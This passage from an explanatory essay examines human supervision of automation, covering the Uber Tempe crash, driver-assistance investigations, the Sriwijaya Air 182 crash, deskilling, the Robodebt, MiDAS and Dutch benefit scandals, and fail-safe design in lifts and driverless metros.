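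Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. The system may hold the readings steady while the problem grows, until it can no longer correct for it and the operator has to take over in a much worse situation. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

### Regaining control

A car moving at 30 metres a second (about 108 km/h) travels 150 metres in the 5 seconds its driver might need to take over. Braking hard on a dry road then takes about another 50 metres. To stop before reaching a stationary vehicle, the car would have to detect it from 200 metres away and warn the driver at once. If the driver needs 10 seconds, the car would have to detect it from 350 metres away.

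An operator who has enough time to step in may still do the wrong thing. Bainbridge described how experienced process operators make a change with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot back and forth. An operator who has only been watching may have lost this skill. If the readings swing after such an operator takes over, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator takes over, so the job demands more skill than usual.

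Accident investigations are the best evidence of how these steps fail in practice. They can't show how often monitoring fails, because investigators rarely examine cases where a person notices a problem and takes over in time.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Experimental software was driving the car, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

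According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second at that point, in case of a false alarm, and to let the operator take control. They had also programmed it not to brake hard if that would only soften a crash rather than prevent it.

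The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start braking in time. The operator therefore failed to notice the woman soon enough, and a handover 1.2 seconds before the impact could hardly have made up for that, since nobody can look up from a phone, work out what is in the road and stop a car in that time.

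The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash. It filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, which could have shown operators using their phones. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. When a British research organisation recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

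In *Death By Uber 4*, an analysis on his own website, Marc Green disputes the emphasis on the operator. He argues that 72 routine trips around the test route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that a term like "automation complacency" places the fault in the person's mind. He is right that Uber should have expected its operators' attention to lapse. But the vigilance decrement affects people who are trying to watch, and this operator had chosen to play a video. A company that relies on people staying attentive for hours should also expect some of them to make that choice.

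### Cars that need an attentive driver

The most automated cars available to most buyers can steer, accelerate and brake on their own, but unlike driverless taxis, they need a driver who watches the road all the time and is ready to take over at any moment. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways, while a monitoring system checks that they are paying attention.

In March 2026 the NTSB presented its findings on two 2024 crashes in which cars using Ford's BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people in total. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away, and that the monitoring systems did not detect glances away from the road. In San Antonio, the driver was probably distracted by the navigation system. *Ford BlueCruise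 Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* (CarComplaints) adds that this driver had received two alerts to watch the road about 30 seconds before the crash. The alerts concerned the driver's attention, and no system had detected the stationary car ahead. In Philadelphia, the driver was drunk and using a phone.

In both crashes, the driver did not notice the danger in time to understand it or take control. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted in WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026), expects drivers who are allowed to take their hands off the wheel to stop paying attention too. Ford pointed out that the NTSB had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That may be true, but it is little reassurance if the equipment works as designed only when the driver is paying attention.

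The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reached a similar conclusion about Tesla's Autopilot. When it closed a nearly three-year investigation in April 2024, NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls and warnings were in some circumstances insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and identified a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The crash count doesn't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, which would require comparing crashes per mile on similar roads. It is better evidence that many drivers misunderstood their job.

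NHTSA's latest investigations concern Tesla's more capable system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In 2026 the agency stepped up an investigation that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars, according to Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*. The investigation was prompted by crashes in which the system didn't alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. The drivers, whose view was also obscured, didn't prevent the crashes either. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nine crashes are under examination. A separate investigation covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the technology.

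It can be hard for outsiders to tell which step failed. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed, Condon reported, so the problem was the driver's use of the controls. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's systems was listed as engaged. The federal records are redacted, so they don't show the public whether the drivers had time to react.

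### Sriwijaya Air 182

The operators in the car crashes were alone, and some were hardly trying to watch. The pilots of Sriwijaya Air flight 182 were professionals with about 23,000 flying hours between them. On 9 January 2021 their Boeing 737 crashed into the sea less than five minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board.

*B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021* summarises the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators. As the aircraft climbed, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, had to reduce thrust. Friction or binding kept the right engine's lever from moving, so the autothrottle pulled the left engine's lever further back to compensate. In about a minute, the left engine's speed fell from 92% to 35% of its reference value, while the right engine stayed at climb power. A safety monitor should have disconnected the autothrottle,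 but it acted late, possibly because a sensor reading was too low.

The uneven power made the aircraft stop its planned right turn and begin to roll left. The pilots' instruments displayed the roll and the difference between the engines, but neither pilot mentioned it. KNKT concluded that they had enough time to notice, and suggested that they trusted the automation too much and assumed the aircraft was turning right as commanded. The control wheel was still deflected to the right, which would have fitted that assumption. The fault resembles the hidden ones Bainbridge described, because the automatic controls had been counteracting the problem as it grew.

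An automatic "bank angle" warning sounded when the aircraft had rolled 37 degrees to the left. The pilots now knew that something was wrong, but the captain turned the wheel further left, perhaps because he thought the aircraft was rolling too far to the right. By the time he reversed this a few seconds later, the roll had reached about 49 degrees. The aircraft hit the sea 23 seconds after it began to descend. The pilots had first failed to notice the roll and then failed to understand it, and they had too little time left to regain control.

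Better monitoring in the cockpit could have prevented the crash, but so could analysis of earlier maintenance and flight data. Maintenance logs contained 65 reports of autothrottle problems since 2013, according to Reuters' *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022). The flight recorder also held data on seven earlier cases of uneven thrust since March 2020, none of which pilots had entered in the technical log. In one of them, with the same captain in command, the aircraft had rolled 41 degrees to the left. Staff analysing these data on the ground would have had days to find the pattern, while the crew had about a minute to recognise it.

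### Losing the skill

Bainbridge worried that early automated plants were "riding on" the skills of operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Researchers have since measured what happens to people who have the skills.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. People who monitor automation need those mental skills, so practice in handling the controls may leave the larger weakness untouched.

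A more recent study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. Doctors still did some examinations without the tool. The share of these in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the tool arrived to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

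The doctors were experienced, so the drop is unlikely to reflect a skill they never learned. But the examinations were not randomly assigned, and patients or workloads may have changed at the same time. If the tool did cause the drop, then when it is unavailable, doctors will find adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients than they did before they started using it. Hospitals relying on old records would therefore overestimate how well doctors work without the tool. It may still be worth using, since the extra adenomas found with it may outnumber those missed without it.

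### Remedies and their measured effects

Cameras that watch the supervisor's eyes are meant to catch lapses of attention, but there is little evidence of how well they work. Ford's monitoring system missed glances away from the road, and the San Antonio driver crashed after two alerts. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that alert the operator within seconds of a glance away and send a report to a supervisor. It also brought back the second operator and limited driving shifts to four hours. The NTSB judged that the cameras and second operator began to address the problem, but it was assessing the design, not a measured fall in lapses. Eye-tracking cameras also can't detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

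Tesla's recall aimed to strengthen the controls that keep Autopilot drivers engaged. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, almost 99%, had received the remedy by January 2026. That figure doesn't show whether drivers became more attentive. When NHTSA closed its original investigation, it opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

Short watches have better experimental support. When Mackworth's observers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance held up. This is practical in a control room with enough staff, but a driver on a motorway can't hand over the car every half hour. Having a second person watch at the same time doesn't always help, since neither of the two pilots on flight 182 noticed the roll.

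Employers can't easily keep human monitors alert by planting faults, either. They can put a false recommendation in a reviewer's pile without harming anyone if someone removes it afterwards, but a deliberate fault in a moving car could kill people. Bainbridge also thought operators would stop trusting a system that failed more often.

Bainbridge's preferred remedy for loss of skill was to have operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The experiment by Wickens and Kessel partly supports this, since people noticed failures better while they were in control, but it doesn't show that the benefit lasts after they go back to watching. Bainbridge also cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

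Where working by hand is impractical, people can practise in simulators. Bainbridge wrote that a crude simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but that teaching fast reactions takes a realistic one. Instructors can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so they have to teach general strategies. Sriwijaya's manual already required training every two years in recovering from dangerous aircraft attitudes, but KNKT found that the absence of national guidance may have made the training inadequate. AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* reports that Indonesia now requires such training for all airline pilots. Crashes are too rare to show easily whether the training works.

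Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the greatest investment in operator training. An airline can schedule simulator sessions for its pilots and ground those who fail, but most car owners get no training in supervising their car's driving software, and nobody tests whether they could take over.

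## Benefit and debt decisions issued without individual review

Three benefit scandals are the usual examples of what happens when nobody checks a computer's decisions. Under a scheme nicknamed Robodebt, Australia billed hundreds of thousands of people for supposed welfare overpayments. Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. The Dutch tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as frauds and made them repay their childcare benefit.

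In the cases that look like the best everyday arguments for keeping a human in the loop, the agencies did more than remove or weaken reviews. They also applied bad rules, left citizens to prove that they owed nothing, and in some cases continued after losing appeals. Any of these failures could have caused the harm, and each explanation makes different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
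|---|---|
| No human review | Cases that staff handled contain far fewer errors, and putting staff back solves the problem |
| An unlawful or inaccurate rule | Staff who apply the rule make the same errors as the software |
| The burden of proof on the citizen | Errors pile up among people who never saw the letter or no longer have the documents |
| Ignored appeals | People who appeal usually win, while the agency keeps deciding everybody else's case the same way |

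More than one explanation can be true. For example, ignored appeals could explain why an error lasted for years, but not why the agency made it.

### Robodebt

Australian law ties income support to what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients declare their earnings to the welfare agency, while employers report wages to the tax office, often as one figure for a whole year. The Robodebt scheme compared the two. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission, reported on the scheme in July 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a law blog post, reproduces much of the report's overview. The scheme's first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

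When the figures differed, the agency told the recipient to go online and explain why. If the recipient didn't reply, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the system spread the total evenly over the period the employer had given. Wherever this average was more than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment and issued a demand for repayment, with a possible 10% penalty.

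Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, claims benefit for the other half and truthfully declares no income. The employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights. If benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the system calculates an overpayment of A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. The student gets a bill for A$2,275 despite owing nothing. An academic who wrote an expert report for the Commission explained in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and others who don't work standard full-time hours.

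In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen because an overpayment was likely. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more specific pay information. Robodebt was meant to avoid this work, because the savings depended on involving as few staff as possible. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files officers had reviewed in a year.

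Recipients found it hard to object. They had to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, though the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online, and the debt notices didn't explain how the debts were calculated. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaged earnings to bill 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through it.

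The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

Much of the early criticism concerned the automation, according to a Senate committee report excerpted by barnoldlaw (2022). But the agency had also run a manual version in 2015, which its successor, Services Australia, lists among the scheme's forms. Staff in that version still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient didn't respond. An employee following that rule would have billed the student for the same A$2,275. The computer had divided 13,000 by 26 correctly, so a person checking the division would have found no error. Restoring a reviewer who had to apply the rule would therefore not have fixed the problem.

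Before 2015, the officers who worked on these files instead found out what each person had earned, and when. Removing them therefore did damage, and Information Age quotes the Royal Commission calling the removal of human intervention a key factor. The officers' slower pace also meant that even a bad rule would have reached far fewer people. At 20,000 files a year, they would have needed about 43 years to get through the first 866,857 cases.

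But the officers protected people through the evidence they gathered, and a computer could also have requested fortnightly pay records from employers and raised no debt without them. A lawful rule would have prevented the debts based on averaged income, with or without a reviewer.

The burden of proof explains many of the individual cases, such as those of people who had moved house and never saw the letter. But some recipients did log on, confirmed that the employer's total was right, and got a bill anyway. Nobody had warned them that the system would average that total.

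The scheme lasted so long because the government ignored appeal rulings against it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, ruled against averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme ran until 2019. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the rule stayed in place for everyone else. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation also failed as a check. The social services department gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion in favour of averaging, and produced the 2014 advice only when pressed.

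### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software followed fixed rules that the agency had written. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

MiDAS compared what employers reported with what claimants had reported. According to the opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (vLex), employers often reported wages by the quarter while people claimed benefits by the week, so the software averaged the quarter's income over all its weeks, even if a claimant had truthfully reported no income in some of them. If the figures didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire.

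Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If they didn't reply, the agency's rules treated them as having committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person indicated that any mistake had been unintentional. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not determine. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the lawsuit is named, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits plus a penalty of $28,380.

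People accused of fraud had 30 days to appeal. But many had stopped claiming by then, so the notices went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. Cahoo conceded that she had deleted the agency's emails and left its letters unread because she was no longer seeking benefits. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court noted that the remaining claimants had been able to challenge the findings at several levels before they lost any money. The state auditor, however, found that poor notice had prevented people from appealing in time and that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

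The state then reviewed its own decisions, which allows a direct comparison of the software with and without staff. The first review covered cases the software had decided alone and found that 20,965 of 22,427 (93%) weren't fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final results for 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the fraud findings in the 40,195 cases the software had decided alone, and 44% in the 22,589 cases the software had started and then passed to an investigator.

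This is the best evidence in the three scandals for the missing-reviewer explanation. At an 85% error rate, the break-even formula implies that even a reviewer who overturned findings at random would have reduced the errors. But the cases that an investigator had handled were still wrong 44% of the time, which is a terrible result. If the software-only cases had matched that rate, the agency would have made about 16,500 fewer false findings, but it would still have made about 27,600.

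The gap between 85% and 44% may also exaggerate what the staff contributed, because the agency didn't assign cases at random and investigators may have received cases with more evidence. A reversal doesn't mean that the person owed nothing. In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people hadn't intended to commit fraud but had still received money they weren't entitled to.

An interim report shows why the staff did so badly. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency listed its reasons for reversing 6,872 of the first 14,454 staff-assisted cases it re-examined:

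| Reason for the reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
| The agency contacted the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| A judge had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Without the averaging cases, the reversal rate would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%. The federal labour department later disallowed averaging, and the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of the people may have been working. But the staff, like the software, had treated averaged wages as proof of fraud. In the cases they handled, the averaging rule did much more harm than carelessness.

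The other reasons involve problems an attentive investigator could have caught. Claimants could have supplied missing facts if someone had reached them, and the cases without an overpayment should never have counted as fraud.

Staff could make fraud decisions themselves, but they used the same decision rules as the software. In Michelle Davison's file, for example, the names of agency employees appear beside every step but one in the period at issue. The agency had posted the questionnaire to an address where she says she no longer lived, and an earlier decision sent there came back as undeliverable. After she updated her address, the agency never resent the questionnaire, and it then found that she had committed fraud. She won a late appeal in 2017.

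The agency's staff had once been more independent-minded. CSG, a consulting firm the state hired, complained that employees were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh on claimants, and advised the agency to reverse this culture. In hindsight, that reluctance was a safeguard. CSG also recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed, but the agency didn't adopt this. Under CSG's plan, an examiner who agreed with the software could have finished the case alone, while one who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which would have encouraged examiners to agree.

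### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

The Dutch tax office had people reviewing suspicious cases throughout. Its computer model scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of containing errors, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, explains that the model had learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality. A high score sent the file to an official for manual review rather than deciding the case.

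Officials reviewing a claim knew that it had a high risk score, but Amnesty International says the tax office gave them no information about why. Several divisions also entered warnings about people into a shared database under different standards, which made it harder for caseworkers to know what a warning meant. According to a blog post archived by the AI Incident Database, officials hastily marked high-risk claims as fraudulent.

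The Dutch officials who reviewed these cases noticed little and had almost nothing to base a decision on. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County had heard the phone call and could use it to judge whether a score was wrong. A Dutch official could read the application, but a family flagged because of its nationality would have looked suspicious before the official opened the file. Amnesty also describes a discriminatory loop, in which the model adapted with experience and flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones. If the model learned from the officials' hasty decisions, their reviews were making it worse.

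The rule was also harsh. For years the tax office read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Even a careful official who found a missing receipt would have had to reclaim thousands of euros. Parents bore the burden of proof while the office treated them as suspects. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) estimates that the office wrongly treated 26,000 recipients as deliberate fraudsters.

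Dutch parents who appealed could lose in court because the judges applied the same rule as the tax office. In Australia, recipients won at the tribunal, but the department kept its rule. Human review of an appeal protects people only if the reviewer may question the rule. DutchNews.nl (2021) quotes Amnesty's description of victims caught in "a vortex of bureaucratic and opaque legal proced[ures]".

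The Dutch scandal is poor evidence that a lack of human review causes harm, because a person did review the files. It does show that a reviewer who has little discretion and isn't told why files were flagged as risky can make a bad system look fair.

### What the governments changed

Michigan made the changes recommended by those who blame the lack of human review. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and the state later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The state refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (State of Michigan, 2019). About 3,000 claimants also shared a $20 million settlement (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024).

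Bringing back human review didn't end the problems. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency decisions they heard, though people tend to appeal only when they have a decent case. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a lawyer said he heard every day from people with similar problems, even though staff now had to review every fraud accusation.

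Manual checking can also leave people waiting. In December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations, and nearly 80% of the claims involved were unpaid, according to a state audit covered by Michigan Capitol Confidential. The pandemic had brought a surge of claims, some of them surely fraudulent, so the new procedure isn't the only cause of the backlog. But the state's caution also harms honest claimants whose money is held up for months. The agency has since awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, Bridge Michigan reports.

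Australia's Federal Court ruled Robodebt unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. In its recommendations on automation, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called for a clear way for people to seek review, plain-language explanations of how automated decisions work, published rules that outside experts could examine, and a body with the power to audit such systems. It also wanted senior officials to hear about tribunal cases that raise important legal questions, so that a lost appeal could lead to a change in the rule. None of these measures requires a person to approve each decision, although a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop".

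A small audit could have caught the errors in Michigan. Since 85% of the software's fraud findings were unsound, an official who investigated ten of them at random would have had a more than 99% chance of finding that at least half were wrong. The official would have had to find out what each claimant had earned and intended, because checking the cases only against the agency's own decision rules would have confirmed all ten.

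The Australian government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but under two of them it need only consider creating a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Accountability for individuals has been slow. In March 2026, eleven years after the first pilots, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its report on the people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

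In the Netherlands, the scandal brought down the government in January 2021, and that December the privacy regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million for how it had handled data on dual nationality, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. A parliamentary inquiry later called for more of a human touch in the government's dealings with the public (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). A few months afterwards, the regulator complained that "very little has changed" and that agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms (DutchNews.nl, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

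## Machines that stop safely instead of calling an operator

The welfare agencies in Australia and Michigan stopped reviewing individual cases and replaced the reviewers with very little. Lifts also run without anyone approving or watching each journey, but building owners let the attendants go only after engineers had built devices to do the attendants' safety work. These devices detect a problem, choose a response and carry it out.

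Machines that run without a supervisor mostly rely on some combination of six things:

- An operating domain, meaning the conditions for which engineers designed a system and in which regulators permit it to work. A lift only has to go up and down one shaft.
- A fail-safe state, which is a condition the system can reach by itself and which limits harm when something goes wrong, such as a lift held by its brake.
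- Interlocks, which make a dangerous action impossible until some condition holds. A microwave oven can't run with its door open.
- Redundant sensors, which measure the same thing separately so that one faulty reading does no harm.
- Self-checks, in which the system tests its own parts and stops if one fails.
- Errors that are cheap to reverse, so that a correction can wait until somebody notices.

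Few machines have all six. A spam filter relies almost entirely on its mistakes being easy to reverse, while an aircraft cannot stop safely in the air and so depends much more on the others.

### The automatic lift

In a typical electric lift, steel ropes run from the car over a wheel to a counterweight, and a motor turns the wheel. A strong spring pushes the brake shut. While current flows, an electromagnet holds the brake open, so in a power cut the spring closes it and stops the car. This happens even if nobody notices the power cut and no computer is working.

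When a passenger presses a button, the lift goes through these steps:

1. The car doors close. A sensor in the doorway reopens them if somebody is in the way.
2. The landing doors lock. An electrical contact in the lock closes only when the bolt is fully home.
3. That contact is one link in a chain of safety switches. Others in the chain open if the car goes too fast or travels past the top or bottom floor.
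4. Current can reach the motor and the brake's magnet only through a complete chain. Once every switch is closed, the brake opens and the car moves.
5. At the chosen floor, the controller lines the car up with the landing and the brake closes. The car's doors unlock the landing doors as they open.

A cut wire in an elevator's safety circuit stops the current, just as an open door does. Engineers therefore don't need to foresee every fault that could break the circuit. If the ropes fail or the car goes too fast, a separate mechanical device drives wedges against the guide rails.

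This design causes some needless stops, and passengers sometimes get stuck. They press an alarm button, someone answers, and a mechanic comes. The mechanic may take an hour, but a passenger in a stuck lift is rarely in danger, so a slow human response is good enough.

Mechanics can also disable the protection. In 2011 a lift in a Manhattan office building moved with its doors open and killed a woman who was stepping in. City investigators found that mechanics had bypassed the door circuit with a wire during maintenance and left the wire in place. Without a supervisor, nobody is there to catch maintenance mistakes like this one.

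### How the attendants disappeared

Engineers developed many of these protections while lifts still had attendants. Gray's *The M-C-K Automatic Safety* describes an interlock for such lifts that two inventors patented from 1915 onwards. It kept the car from moving with the doors open, and kept the doors shut unless the car was at the landing.

Push-button lifts without attendants were running in private houses and small apartment buildings around 1900, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. Tall buildings with fast lifts kept their operators. In February 1925 the manufacturer Otis applied for a patent on a system for such buildings in which the operator only pressed floor buttons, worked the doors and started the car. The operator's panel also had several emergency controls, including a switch that cut the motor's power and applied the brakes. In May, Otis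 applied to patent a version with no operator. Passengers got the floor buttons and the emergency switch, and a weight sensor under the floor detected whether anyone was in the car.

The attendants stayed for decades after that, partly because passengers didn't trust a lift without one. Gizmodo quotes Lee Gray, the historian who wrote both articles, on early riders who "walked in and looked and walked right back out". In September 1945 about 15,000 workers in New York went on strike. The Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945) reported that thousands of people were still unable to work on the fifth day, and Gizmodo puts the city's lost taxes at $100 million. The strike gave owners a good reason to buy machines that Otis had designed twenty years earlier.

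The unions argued that operators kept people safe. In a 1953 news report in the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old press clippings about new technology, a union president said that operators could have prevented assaults, robberies and even murders in apartment buildings. Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963) cites another union president's estimate that New York had 10,000 lift operators, down from 35,000 in 1950. It also describes young women who were afraid to board an empty lift and waited for one with several people in it.

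The door lock and the brake had replaced the attendant in running the lift, but neither could deter a robber. An owner should therefore find out what else a supervisor does before removing them. Building owners could still deter robbers in other ways, such as by putting a porter in the lobby, without putting someone back at the controls.

### Driverless metros

A metro train has a wider operating domain than a lift, but still a narrow one. It runs on its own track, with no level crossings and no other traffic. The industry grades train automation from 0 to 4, and at grade 4 (GoA4) the train starts, stops, operates its doors and responds to faults with no staff on board.

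Many newer lines space their trains by radio. Each train regularly reports its position, and a computer beside the line sends back the farthest point the train may reach, a safe margin behind the train in front. An onboard computer keeps checking that the train can still stop before that point. A train moving at 20 metres a second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 200 metres to stop. The computer applies the brakes if the limit gets too close, and the train also stops if the radio messages stop arriving.

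On many lines a glass wall separates the platform from the track. Its doors open only when a train has stopped in line with them, and the train can't leave until both sets of doors have locked. Some lines, such as those of Vancouver's SkyTrain, instead use sensors that stop trains if something falls onto the track.

At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one fully automated metro line, up from 13 in 2000, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) by UITP, the international association of public transport operators and authorities. These lines totalled 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metros. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 1,026 km in 2018 and projected that this would triple by 2023 if projects stayed on schedule, so growth was fast but slower than planned. Another study that UITP took part in put the 2023 length at 1,686 km and projected more than 3,400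 km by 2030, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*. Riyadh has since opened a 176 km driverless network, which Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros* (2025) ranks as the longest in the world.

The safety record of these lines looks good. Staffed lines have had several disasters in which the driver failed to stop or slow down. In 1975 a London Underground train ran into the end of a tunnel at Moorgate, killing 43 people, and in 2006 a metro train in Valencia took a curve too fast and derailed, also killing 43. No driverless metro has had an accident on that scale. But according to UITP, driverless lines made up only 6% of the world's metro length in 2013, so even if they were as dangerous per kilometre as the others, we would expect about 16 disasters on staffed lines for each one on a driverless line. Driverless lines are also newer,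 and many have platform walls, which would make a staffed line safer too.

Serious accidents have happened on driverless lines. In 2019 a train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring at least 14 people. A wire carrying the direction signal to the motors had broken, and the motors kept their previous direction. A broken wire in a lift's safety chain stops the car, but the designers of this train had let it keep moving without a signal. In 2021 two trains collided on a driverless line in Kuala Lumpur, injuring more than 200 people. One was empty, and a member of staff was driving it by hand in the wrong direction.

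Having a driver on board also doesn't guarantee that someone will catch a signalling fault. In Washington in 2009, a train under automatic control ran into a stopped train that the track circuits had failed to detect. The operator applied the emergency brake too late, and she and eight passengers died.

Driverless lines still have plenty of staff. People in a control room watch the cameras, answer passengers on the intercom, change the timetable and send colleagues to a stranded train. Other staff move around the stations and trains, and technicians inspect the doors, signals and brakes. Nobody approves departures, but someone has to organise an evacuation if smoke fills a tunnel. Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* describes operators' research on staffing and emergency management as well as platform doors. Control-room staff have minutes to deal with an ill passenger or a broken-down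 train, but a passenger caught in a door needs a faster response, so the interlocks have to handle it.

### Mistakes that are cheap to undo

Spam filters run unsupervised even though they make many mistakes, because most of the mistakes do little harm. A filter moves suspected junk to a separate folder, and the owner can move a message back with one click. If someone gets 50 genuine messages a day and the filter misfiles 1 in 1,000, it will misfile one every 20 days on average. To approve each of the filter's decisions, they would have to look at all their junk mail, which is the work the filter saves.

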